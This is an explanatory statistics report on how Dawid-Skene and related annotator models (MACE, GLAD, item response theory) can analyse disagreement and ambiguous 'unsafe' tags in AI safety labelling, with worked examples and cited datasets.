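# Annotator models and labels with more than one meaning: Dawid-Skene methods applied to AI safety labelling

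## What a safety label records and why labellers disagree

Safety labels are short judgements about conversations with AI systems, for instance that a conversation is unsafe or that the system refused to help. People make them, and language models now make many of them too. Developers use the labels to train models, reward good behaviour during training and test the result. Labellers often disagree, and two who choose the same word may mean different things by it. Annotator models are statistical tools for studying that disagreement. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates from the labels alone how often each labeller mistakes one category for another.

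### From conversation to label

An item is the thing being labelled, usually a whole conversation or one reply from it. An annotator is the person or language model that labels it. A tag is the visible label the annotator picks, such as "unsafe" or "refusal".

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the usual routine for labelling data. A team designs the task and writes instructions, two or more annotators independently label a sample, and the team measures how well they agree. If agreement is too low, the team revises the task or the instructions and tests again. Once agreement is high enough, a single annotator labels each remaining item. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harmful Arabic prompts for testing language models, used a similar process. Two experts judged the same 500 prompts and agreed on whether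 the prompt was harmful in 94.4% of cases. A single annotator then judged each of the other 10,254.

Other teams have several annotators label every item. For *AEGIS2.0*, a safety dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had at least three of their twelve annotators label each of some 29,000 items. Following eight-step instructions, annotators read the text in context, choose as few hazard categories as will cover it (violence, harassment, threats and so on), and mark it "Safe" if it is not toxic or "Needs Caution" if they cannot tell. One cue in the instructions is whether the text makes the reader uncomfortable, which will surely vary between readers. Agreement was about 74%.

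Ghosh and colleagues then reduced these choices to one tag per item by majority vote, the standard method, counting any hazard category as "unsafe". "Unsafe" won on 15,012 items, "Safe" on 10,196 and "Needs Caution" on 3,840. The team used the merged tags to train safety classifiers, which mark prompts or replies as harmful or safe, and counted "Needs Caution" as safe for this training. The final tag for about 13% of the items therefore depended on a choice the team made after the annotators had finished. Developers use safety classifiers to filter what goes into and comes out of a chatbot and to score other models, so a quirk in the tags can affect both filtering and scoring.

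A majority vote hides disagreement, because two votes to one produce the same tag as three to none. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the method always discards the less popular view, whether the annotators who held it were careless or had noticed something the rest missed. Some teams use a referee instead. For another part of SalamahBench, two experts labelled 1,440 model replies and a third person settled their disagreements. Such a procedure produces a gold label, a tag that everyone afterwards treats as correct.

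### One tag, several senses

A sense of a tag is the condition under which an annotator applies it. A polysemous label is a tag that annotators apply in two or more senses.

Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, asked online workers whether the shoes in photographs were "open", and showed every worker the same dictionary definition, about gaps and spaces. The word still had several meanings, because a shoe could be open at the toe, at the heel, or at both. Kovashka and Grauman use "polysemy" only for words like "bank", whose meanings a dictionary can list, and call finer differences "shades". For safety labels, it is more convenient to use "polysemy" for both, because an annotator model works the same way however much the meanings differ.

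They also doubt that rewriting a definition helps with many such words, because people use the same definition differently. In safety work, a specific instruction such as "judge only the reply" may help more, but it may also fail. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, observe that many safety datasets contain a user's request and a model's reply but only one safe-or-unsafe label for the pair. Annotators may then judge the whole exchange when the instructions ask about only the reply, or the other way round. The researchers found real annotators who judged the whole exchange.

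Ghosh and colleagues faced a related difficulty because they had annotators tag whole conversations, to keep the work manageable. A vote of "unsafe" left it unclear whether the model had said anything wrong, since the user might have asked for help with a crime and been refused. To find out, the team had three language models vote on the replies in the conversations that annotators had called unsafe.

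### Four sources of disagreement

Language models also disagree as annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on roughly 10 to 20% of the replies. For both people and models, it helps to separate four sources of disagreement.

Slips are labels that annotators would correct on a second look, such as those caused by a misclick or a skimmed reply. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks, though not all of these inconsistencies are necessarily slips.

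Difficult items make every annotator less reliable, often because the context needed to choose a label is missing. The AEGIS2.0 instructions give the example of a remark that somebody wants to hurt the speaker, with no surrounding text to show whether it is a joke.

Annotators read the tag differently when they apply it under different conditions. This often happens because of policy ambiguity, which is wording in the instructions that permits more than one reading. In an example from Oesterling and colleagues, a rule against "offensive language" leaves unclear whether quoting such language to teach about it breaks the rule.

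Even when annotators read the instructions the same way, they may judge harm differently because their values differ, which is called value pluralism. For example, two people may agree that the tag concerns only the reply and agree on what the reply says, but disagree about whether its crude joke about religion is harmful.

These categories overlap more than the list suggests. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement: policy ambiguity, value pluralism and "operational failures", in which annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. The last category includes both misclicks and a steady habit of judging the whole conversation when the instructions said to judge the reply. Misclicks scatter, but the habit produces the same departure every time and looks just like a second sense of the tag, so this section groups it with different readings. Oesterling and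 colleagues concede that the line between readings and values is also blurry, because clarifying a vague rule usually requires somebody to decide what counts as harm, and that decision may expose a difference in values. Xu and Jurgens add that the sources interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may split annotators according to their backgrounds.

These causes of disagreement need different remedies. A team can reduce slips with training and spot checks, and it can fix ambiguous wording by rewriting it. Neither does much about a difference in values, where the team has to decide whose judgement the label should express. Majority voting works for slips if most annotators are usually right and their slips are independent, because the slips then tend to cancel out. When annotators differ in their interpretations or values, the vote goes to whichever view happened to be more common among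 the people the team hired.

### Agreement beyond chance

Teams usually report disagreement as a single number. The plain percentage of items on which two annotators agree is flattering when one tag is rare, because two people who call nearly everything safe will mostly agree even if they scatter their few "unsafe" tags at random. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

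A is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. C is the share on which they would agree if each assigned tags at random, in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each label the same 1,000 conversations. Each marks 5% of them unsafe, and they agree on 92%. The counts must then be these:

| | Ben: unsafe | Ben: safe |
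|---|---|---|
| Ana: unsafe | 10 | 40 |
| Ana: safe | 40 | 910 |

By chance, both would say "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the conversations and "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The raw agreement of 92% looks much better than the kappa of 0.16, but neither figure shows why the labellers disagreed, because any of the four sources could have produced this table.

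If Ana and Ben label the same 1,000 conversations, and both tag 10 as unsafe, Ana alone tags 40, Ben alone tags 40 and neither tags the other 910, their disagreement could have any of four sources. The first is slips. These are the counts to expect if nine conversations are truly unsafe and each annotator independently mislabels a little over 4% of items. The second is difficult items. The same counts are expected if 750 conversations are plainly safe and 250 are borderline, and each annotator independently calls a borderline conversation unsafe one time in five. Third, Ana may tag harmful replies while Ben tags harmful requests, with 10 conversations containing both, 40 only a harmful reply and 40 only a harmful request. Fourth, both may judge the reply alone, but Ana objects to crude jokes and Ben to amateur medical advice, with 10 replies containing both and 40 containing each without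 the other. Kappa is about 0.16 in every case because it is calculated only from the four counts. If the tags can distinguish these sources at all, doing so requires the full record of who tagged which item.

Comparing kappas between tags is also risky because the tags can differ in how much agreement is expected by chance. The two experts who labelled replies for SalamahBench agreed on 90.83% of the refusal tags and 85.83% of the safety tags, yet kappa was lower for refusal (0.669) than for safety (0.714). Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 72% for refusal and 50% for safety, which left less room to improve on chance for refusal. The same experts also recorded which variety of Arabic each reply was in. They agreed on 98.12% of replies, but kappa was only 0.419, which Abdelnasser and colleagues attribute to the great majority of replies being in Modern Standard Arabic.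 These lower kappas don't show that the experts couldn't tell one variety from another, or that "refusal" is a vaguer word than "unsafe".

A high kappa does not guarantee accurate labels either. Passonneau and Carpenter note that agreement figures do not distinguish one annotator from another, so when two people differ, the figure does not show which is more accurate. Shared mistakes raise the score. Two people who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would score a perfect 1, and two annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will also score highly.

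### An invented example

This report uses an invented dataset throughout to illustrate the two senses of "unsafe". Half of its conversations are harmless, such as one in which a user asks how to bleed a radiator and gets an answer. In another 30%, the user makes a harmful request and the system replies safely, such as by declining to help someone break into a neighbour's email account. In the remaining 20%, the user makes a harmful request and the system gives a harmful reply, explaining how to do it.

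Some annotators tag a conversation "unsafe" when the reply is harmful (the reply sense). Others do so when anything in the conversation is harmful, whether the user or the system wrote it (the conversation sense).

| Kind of conversation | Share | Correct tag in the reply sense | Correct tag in the conversation sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless throughout | 50% | safe | safe |
| Harmful request, safe reply | 30% | safe | unsafe |
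| Harmful request, harmful reply | 20% | unsafe | unsafe |

Seven annotators in ten use the reply sense and three in ten use the conversation sense. For every kind of conversation, each annotator has a 5% chance of mistakenly choosing the opposite of the tag that their own sense calls for. All of them agree about which requests and which replies are harmful. Apart from these mistakes, the two groups disagree only when a harmful request gets a safe reply.

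## Annotator confusion and the Dawid-Skene model

Unlike kappa, the Dawid-Skene model uses the full record of who tagged which item. Fitting it estimates how common each category is, how each annotator labels items in each category, and how likely each item is to belong to each category.

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the model for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Doctors who take a history from the same patient may record different answers, and the true answer may not be on file. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without it.

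### The parts of the model

Every item has a latent class, an unobserved category that the statistician infers from the tags. There are as many classes as tag values, so for safety labels there might be a class of unsafe conversations and a class of safe ones. We write π_k for the proportion of items in class k.

Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table with one row per class and one column per tag. The entry θ_j(k, t) is the probability that annotator j picks tag t for an item of class k, so each row adds up to 1. Because the matrices are separate, the model can represent one annotator who often misses unsafe conversations and another who often flags safe ones.

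In the invented dataset, suppose that the latent classes follow the reply sense, so that a conversation belongs to the unsafe class exactly when its reply is harmful. The two kinds of annotator then have these matrices:

| Latent class | Reply-sense annotator says "unsafe" | says "safe" | Conversation-sense annotator says "unsafe" | says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (harmful reply) | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
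| Safe (safe reply) | 5% | 95% | 39% | 61% |

The 39% is an average over the two kinds of conversation with a safe reply. A conversation-sense annotator tags 95% of those with a harmful request and 5% of those with a harmless request "unsafe", so the overall rate is (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05) / 0.80, or about 0.39. Most of this "confusion" comes from reading the tag differently. In the Dawid-Skene model, an error rate is only how often an annotator's labels differ from the latent class, for any reason.

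Dawid and Skene also assume that annotators' tags are conditionally independent given an item's latent class. If a conversation is in the unsafe class, learning that one annotator missed it does not change the chance that another will miss it. This assumption simplifies the mathematics because the annotators' probabilities multiply. It fails if, for example, two conversation-sense annotators both flag the same refused requests.

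The probability of all the tags on item i is then

P(tags on item i) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

Here y_ij is the tag that annotator j gave to item i. The product Π runs over the annotators who tagged the item, so annotators need not all label the same items. The sum Σ runs over the classes because the item's class is unknown. Multiplying these probabilities across all the items gives the likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the proportions and matrices that make the recorded tags most probable.

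### Working out one item by hand

Suppose that 30% of conversations are unsafe. Carla picks the right tag 90% of the time, for safe and unsafe conversations alike. Dan and Eve are right only 60% of the time. Carla tags a conversation "unsafe", while Dan and Eve tag it "safe". For each class, multiply its proportion by the probability of each annotator's tag:

- Unsafe: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432
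- Safe: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0252

The probability that the conversation is unsafe is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 0.63. A majority vote would have called it safe.

This calculation is sometimes easier to follow in odds. The odds of "unsafe" start at 3 to 7, or 0.43. Carla's tag multiplies them by 9, because she is nine times as likely to say "unsafe" about an unsafe conversation as about a safe one. Dan's and Eve's tags each multiply them by two thirds. The resulting odds are 1.71, which is the same probability as before, 0.63. This result depends heavily on the starting proportion. If only 10% of conversations were unsafe, the same three tags would give a probability of about 0.31, and the more probable label would be "safe", as the majority tagged it.

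Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the weight given to an annotator's tag depends on the annotator's biases as well as their accuracy. For example, an annotator might tag 99% of unsafe conversations "unsafe", but also 40% of safe ones. An "unsafe" tag from this annotator multiplies the odds that a conversation is unsafe by only about 2.5, while a "safe" tag divides them by 60, so no single weight would be right for both tags. A spammer who says "safe" 90% of the time regardless of the content has two identical rows in their confusion matrix. Their tags multiply the odds by exactly 1, so nobody has to remove them from the data.

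### Estimating everything at once

Carla's accuracy was given in that example, but in practice nobody knows the proportions or the matrices. We could estimate the matrices by counting if we knew the classes, but the calculation above needs the matrices to work out the classes. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm gets around this circularity by alternating between estimating the classes and estimating the matrices.

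It needs a first guess at q_i(k), the probability that item i is in class k. A common choice is the share of the item's annotators who picked the matching tag. Two steps then repeat until the numbers stop changing:

1. **Maximisation.** Re-estimate the proportions and matrices, treating the current class probabilities as fractional counts. The new π_k is the average of q_i(k) over all items. The new θ_j(k, t) is the sum of q_i(k) over the items that annotator j tagged t, divided by the sum of q_i(k) over all the items that annotator j tagged.
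2. **Expectation.** Re-estimate each item's class probabilities from the new proportions and matrices, as in the hand calculation: q_i(k) is π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.

For example, the conversation with a 0.63 probability of being unsafe counts as 0.63 of an unsafe conversation and 0.37 of a safe one. Carla's "unsafe" tag adds 0.63 to her tally of unsafe conversations caught and 0.37 to her tally of false alarms.

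Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". No iteration lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one, so people often run it from several starting points.

### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Dawid and Skene tried the model on ratings of 45 patients awaiting surgery. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each patient and rated the patient's health from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so there were seven ratings per patient and 315 in all.

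Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted these data with a Bayesian version of the model. They estimated that 38% of patients were in class 1, 41% in class 2, 14% in class 3 and 8% in class 4. The first anaesthetist gave class 1 patients a 1 about 86% of the time, a 2 about 10% of the time, and a 3 or a 4 about 2% of the time each. The other anaesthetists were fairly accurate too, and most errors were off by one point.

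The fitted model assigned 40 of the 45 patients to a class with near certainty. One of the five doubtful cases had received three 1s and four 2s, and the model put the probability of class 2 at 0.60. These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, because nobody had the patients' true classes to check them against. For instance, the model treats three readings of one form by the same anaesthetist as independent evidence, which is a generous assumption.

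### Why three annotators can replace an answer key

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, begin by counting the unknowns to see whether tags alone could reveal annotators' error rates. With two classes, each annotator has two error rates, one for each class, and the proportion of items in one class is also unknown. Two annotators therefore give five unknowns, but their tags form only four patterns, and because the pattern frequencies must add up to 1, only three of them are free. Three annotators give seven unknowns and eight patterns, so there are just enough free frequencies to match the unknowns.

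Having enough numbers does not guarantee a solution, but *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) derives one for three medical tests for the same disease. The same formulas work for Carla, Dan and Eve.

Over many conversations, Carla says "unsafe" 34% of the time and Dan 46%. If their tags were independent, both would say "unsafe" on 15.64% of conversations. They both do so on 19%, an excess of 3.36 percentage points. The excess is the same for Carla and Eve, but only 0.84 points for Dan and Eve. Anyone can compute these figures from the tags alone. They suggest that Carla is the most accurate, because Dan and Eve each agree with her beyond chance far more than they do with each other.

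The algebra turns that suggestion into numbers. Let d be the gap between how often an annotator says "unsafe" about unsafe conversations and about safe ones, which is 0.8 for Carla and 0.2 for Dan and Eve. Under conditional independence, the excess agreement of two annotators is

excess(1, 2) = π(1 − π) × d₁ × d₂

where π is the proportion of unsafe conversations. Multiply Carla's two excesses together and divide by Dan and Eve's. Dan's and Eve's gaps cancel, leaving π(1 − π) × d², with d now standing for Carla's gap alone:

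0.0336 × 0.0336 / 0.0084 = 0.1344

Only π is still missing, and it comes from the three-way association, which measures how the three annotators' departures from their own average rates go together. Here it is 0.002688. Pepe and Janes divide it by the square root of the product of the three pairwise excesses and call the result V. Once more the gaps cancel:

V = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)) = 0.873

This gives π(1 − π) = 1 / (4 + V²) = 0.21, so π is either 0.3 or 0.7. If we take 0.3, Carla's gap is √(0.1344 / 0.21) = 0.8. Given her overall rate of 34%, she labels 90% of unsafe conversations and 10% of safe ones as "unsafe", the same rates the example started with.

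Pepe and Janes wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the proportion depends only on V. The standard formula for skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, provides one. V is the skewness of the latent class, which is zero when the classes are equally common and grows as one gets rarer.

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would recover its parameters, apart from the naming of the classes. The argument shows that the two-class model with three annotators is identifiable if conditional independence holds and all three annotators' tags are related to the class. If Dan tagged at random, his excess agreement with Eve would be zero, and the formula for Carla would divide by zero. Estimates from limited data become unreliable well before Dan's tagging is random. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of Dan and Eve's excess agreement would be about 0.008,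 roughly as large as the excess itself. Fitting the model with weak annotators therefore requires many more items or additional annotators.

Walter and Irwig give a real example. Three radiologists examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model put the proportion of men with thickening at 5.4%, and gave higher miss rates than a comparison with the majority did:

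| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, judged by the majority | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Cases missed, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, judged by the majority | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False alarms, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Pepe and Janes's formulas give the same estimates from the eight pattern counts. Judging the readers against the majority vote makes them look better than they are, partly because each reader's own vote counts towards the majority, and partly because a case that only one reader spots is counted as healthy. But there were few cases, so the standard errors of the miss rates are large, from 11 to 17 percentage points.

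Walter and Irwig say that reader 2 may have been less accurate or may have used different diagnostic strategies, and that the results would also fit correlated errors by readers 1 and 3. Safety labels present the same difficulty, and three annotators cannot resolve it. Their labels give seven free numbers, all of which are used to estimate the model's seven unknowns, so none remain for testing its assumptions. Adding a fourth annotator would leave six for that.

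### Which class is "unsafe"?

The formula for π gave two solutions, 0.3 and 0.7. In the second, 70% of conversations are unsafe, Carla is wrong 90% of the time, and Dan and Eve are wrong 60% of the time. The latent classes are the same two groups of conversations with their names swapped, and the likelihood is identical. With four classes, as for the anaesthetists, there are 24 ways to assign the names. More data cannot show which assignment is right, because the model predicts the same tags under all of them.

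The tags alone cannot settle it. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) propose several constraints in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, including that for every class the correct tag is more likely than any wrong one. In the example, this rules out the solution in which Carla is nearly always wrong. Starting EM from the annotators' votes usually has the same effect, because the class that begins with most of the "unsafe" tags tends to keep them. A team can also check a few gold labels and choose the class names that fit them best.

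Constraints and vote-based starts rely on most annotators being better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter note that a few annotators who always give the wrong answer do no harm, since the model can learn to reverse their tags, but that with too many of them the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies". Naming a class "unsafe" means only that annotators tend to tag its conversations "unsafe", and does not establish what those conversations have in common.

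### Priors, pooling and spammers

Maximum likelihood can produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which can let a single rating override all the others. One of the 45 patients received five 3s and two 4s, yet the 1979 solution placed the patient in class 4. The second anaesthetist gave a 4 to only three patients, and the solution placed all three in class 4. It therefore estimated that this anaesthetist had zero chance of giving a 4 to a class 3 patient, so their 4 for this patient ruled out class 3 regardless of the other six ratings.

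A Bayesian version avoids such vetoes by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. Pullin and colleagues' default prior for each row of a confusion matrix has about the weight of eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. With this prior, the same patient has a 0.98 probability of belonging to class 3. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, recommends a more optimistic prior, which for two tags centres on annotators who are right five times in six. Priors of this kind also help to settle which name belongs to which class, since they make better-than-chance annotators more plausible.

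Another difficulty is the number of parameters. With five anaesthetists and four classes, the model has 63 free parameters to estimate from 315 ratings. Pooling information across annotators can reduce this difficulty. Complete pooling assigns all annotators the same confusion matrix. Partial pooling, as in the hierarchical Dawid-Skene model, treats each annotator's matrix as a draw from a population. Estimates for someone who labelled only ten items are therefore close to the average, while estimates for someone who labelled thousands depend mostly on their own labels.

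One can also simplify the matrices themselves by making all the wrong tags for a given class equally likely. In Pullin and colleagues' figures, this variant predicts the anaesthetists' ratings less well than the full model, although their text describes it as slightly preferred. The figures make more sense, because anaesthetists who err by one point do not spread their errors evenly across the wrong tags.

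Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* because they were concerned about online workers who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. In MACE, each annotator labels honestly with some probability, called credibility, and always picks the true class when doing so. Otherwise the annotator spams, choosing a class according to personal preferences and ignoring the item. With four classes, MACE needs four numbers per annotator, while a full confusion matrix needs twelve. However, MACE cannot represent someone who confuses two particular classes and gets the others right.

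With two tags this drawback does not arise, because any annotator who is better than chance fits MACE's description. Credibility is then the gap d from the three-annotator argument. But the description can be misleading. If the latent classes followed the reply sense, a conversation-sense annotator in the invented dataset would have a credibility of 0.95 − 0.39 = 0.56. MACE would represent this annotator as spamming on 44% of conversations, mostly by choosing "unsafe", even though the annotator had read every conversation and made mistakes on 5%.

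### How well the models recover expert labels

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, fitted six models to four language datasets and compared the results with expert labels and with a majority vote. Three datasets came from paid online workers, with ten labels per item. In one of them, workers judged whether one text followed from another. The fourth came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which 294 players marked what phrases in a text referred to. These are the accuracies for the majority vote and for four of the models (the remaining two include item difficulty, as does the model that Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, later proposed):

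| Method | Does one text follow from another? (800 items) | Phrase Detectives (5,892 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One matrix for all annotators | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Hierarchical Dawid-Skene | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| MACE | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On the other two datasets every method scored the same, 0.99 on one and 0.94 on the other. Modelling individual annotators seems to help when they differ a lot. In Phrase Detectives, a few good players made most of the annotations and many weaker players made the rest. Paun and colleagues think this is why the hierarchical model did poorly there, since it assumes a single population and pulls its estimate of each annotator towards the average. On the paid workers' judgements, Dawid-Skene did only slightly better than the majority vote, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Paun and colleagues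 corrected for multiple comparisons.

They also tested how well each model predicted tags they had held back. On the smallest dataset, with 177 items and 34 annotators, Dawid-Skene predicted worst of the six models. It had to estimate 204 numbers to describe annotators who were nearly all more than 95% accurate, and it overfitted, fitting chance patterns as if they were real habits. The hierarchical model did much better.

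Phrase Detectives also came with a list of players who had confessed to spamming. Paun and colleagues examined one whose estimated confusion matrix had almost the same row for every class. Whatever a phrase's true class, the player said at least 92% of the time that it referred to something new. MACE gave this player a credibility of zero. The median confessed spammer still agreed with the experts on 55% of items, because new references are so common. In a safety dataset where most conversations are harmless, someone who always answered "safe" would have even higher accuracy, but their confusion matrix would show that they gave the same answer for every class.

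### Ambiguous words and ambiguous tags

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to a task that seems close to the problem of polysemous labels. They took 45 English words, such as "help", "date" and "meet", with about 1,000 sentences for most of them. For each sentence, 20 to 25 of the 228 untrained workers chose which of the word's meanings in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, the writer intended. Trained students had earlier labelled largely the same sentences, mostly with one student per sentence.

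The students had often disagreed when several of them labelled the same sentence. For 20 of the 45 words, their agreement beyond chance was below 0.5, on a scale much like kappa's. But for 42 of the words, the model gave one meaning a probability above 0.99 in at least 80% of the sentences. For "help", it did so in 81% of the sentences, although the students' agreement was only 0.26. The crowd's labels were also cheaper, at $0.33 per finished label compared with $0.70 for the students'.

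These probabilities measure how strongly the workers' tags favour one class under the model, not how accurate the labels are. With more than 20 labels per sentence, the probability can approach 1 even if each annotator is only modestly accurate, and it will be too high if annotators share the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter had no independent truth for the sentences. They prefer the model's labels to the students' because the model's labels come with a stated certainty and draw on many people. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show which labels are right when the two sets disagree.

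The task also differs from safety labelling in that the ambiguous word was in the items, and each tag was meant to have one sense. "Help" has several meanings, but the tag "meaning 1 of help" stands for a single dictionary entry, so every tag has its own latent class. A polysemous label such as "unsafe" is itself ambiguous, so two annotators can understand a conversation in exactly the same way and still disagree about whether the label applies.

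In 19% of the sentences with "meet", the students chose "fill or meet a want or need" while the largest group of workers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of WordNet dropped the sense the workers chose. The two senses were probably never clearly distinct, and the students and workers probably drew the line between them in different places. A standard Dawid-Skene model has one latent class for each tag and one true class for each item, so it has to treat such a difference as error by either the students or the workers.

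## Item difficulty and how models estimate it

Some conversations are harder to label than others, and the Dawid-Skene model cannot represent this. Each annotator's confusion matrix has a single row for unsafe conversations, so the model gives the annotator the same chance of catching a veiled threat as an open one.

Suppose five annotators are each right about 95% of clear conversations but only 55% of blurred ones, and one conversation in five is blurred. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 87%, which understates their skill on clear conversations and overstates it on blurred ones. If four of the five tag a blurred conversation "unsafe", and the two classes are equally common, an accuracy of 87% implies a 0.997 probability that the conversation is unsafe. At their real accuracy of 55%, the probability is only 0.65.

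This error can be detected in the votes. In the example, all five annotators agree on about 63% of conversations, but a model that assumed 87% accuracy on every conversation would predict only 50%. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, found the same kind of misfit in two real datasets. In one, five dentists looked for decay in about 4,000 X-rays, and in the other, online workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. For both, the Dawid-Skene model predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes.

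### GLAD

In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model with a place for difficulty. They called it GLAD, for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". Each annotator has an ability a, each item has a clarity c, and the probability of a correct tag is the logistic function of their product:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × c))

An annotator with ability 2 labels an item of clarity 1 correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. If the clarity is only 0.1, the probability is 0.55. Doubling the annotator's ability to 4 raises these figures to 0.98 and 0.60, so the extra ability helps less on the unclear item. If either clarity or ability is zero, the probability is 0.5. An annotator with negative ability is usually wrong, either out of malice or because of what Whitehill and colleagues call "a consistent misunderstanding".

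In GLAD, each tag shifts the log-odds of the item's class by a × c, where a is the annotator's ability and c is the item's clarity. Clarity therefore scales the effect of every tag on an item equally. If the two classes are equally common and the abilities are fixed, clarity can change how probable the more likely class is, but not which class that is. However, including clarity in the model also changes the estimated abilities, which can change which class is more likely.

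A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues illustrates this. Fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, of which half were easy and half were hard. Everyone was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad annotators 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. Averaged over all the images, the good annotators were right 97.5% of the time and the bad ones 77%. At those rates, one good annotator's vote is worth about three bad ones, but on the hard images it should be worth about eighteen. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1. The error rates fit only the reverse, because a majority made up mostly of good annotators would almost never be wrong.)

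The simulation suits GLAD because bad annotators score close to chance on hard images, as GLAD's formula predicts. The gain was smaller on real data. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD agreed with two trained experts on 78% of the photographs, while the majority vote agreed with them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs.

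### Telling a hard item from a weak annotator

A wrong label may be due to a weak annotator or an unclear item. A model can separate the two only if annotators label some of the same items.

Suppose Ana is right about 90% of one batch of conversations and Ben is right about 70% of another. Ben may be less able, or his batch may be harder. Carla labels both batches. If she is right about 90% of each, the batches are equally hard for her, and Ben is probably less able than Ana. If she is right about 90% of Ana's batch but only 70% of Ben's, his batch is harder, and he may be just as able as Ana.

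In practice the correct tags are unknown, so GLAD has to estimate them too. It uses the EM algorithm, as the Dawid-Skene model does, but its maximisation step adjusts abilities and clarities gradually to improve the fit, because they are multiplied together and cannot be found by counting tags. Doubling every ability and halving every clarity would leave all the products unchanged, so a prior has to set the scale.

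Clarity is usually much harder to estimate than ability. If ten annotators share 1,000 conversations and each conversation gets three tags, each annotator's ability is estimated from 300 tags and each conversation's clarity from three. Three tags can only be unanimous or split two to one, so they give very little information about a single conversation. GLAD must estimate 1,010 numbers from these data, while a two-tag Dawid-Skene model must estimate only 21. In simulations with 4 to 20 annotators per image, Whitehill and colleagues found that adding annotators improved the estimates of both ability and clarity.

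GLAD also describes annotators in less detail than a confusion matrix does. It gives each annotator only one ability value, so it cannot represent somebody who catches nearly all unsafe conversations but also flags many safe ones. With more than two tags, the version in *Peerannot* (2024), a software library for labels from online workers, treats all the wrong tags as equally likely.

### Item response theory

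Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version of item response theory for cases in which the answers are unknown. Item response theory is the statistical study of tests. Its models estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question, normally with an answer key. In the simplest, the Rasch model, ability and difficulty are subtracted rather than multiplied:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

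Here b is the item's difficulty. In the Rasch model, an annotator with ability 2 has a 0.73 chance of being right about an item of difficulty 1, and a 0.12 chance with one of difficulty 4. The model can therefore represent an item that misleads most people, such as a drug sale in slang that sounds like a pizza order, whereas in GLAD nobody with positive ability can do worse than chance. If that item has difficulty 4, an annotator with ability 5, who perhaps knows the slang, has a 0.73 chance of being right about it.

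Two common extensions add more properties of the item. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap a − b by the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates able annotators from weak ones. The three-parameter model also includes a guessing rate, below which the chance of a correct answer cannot fall.

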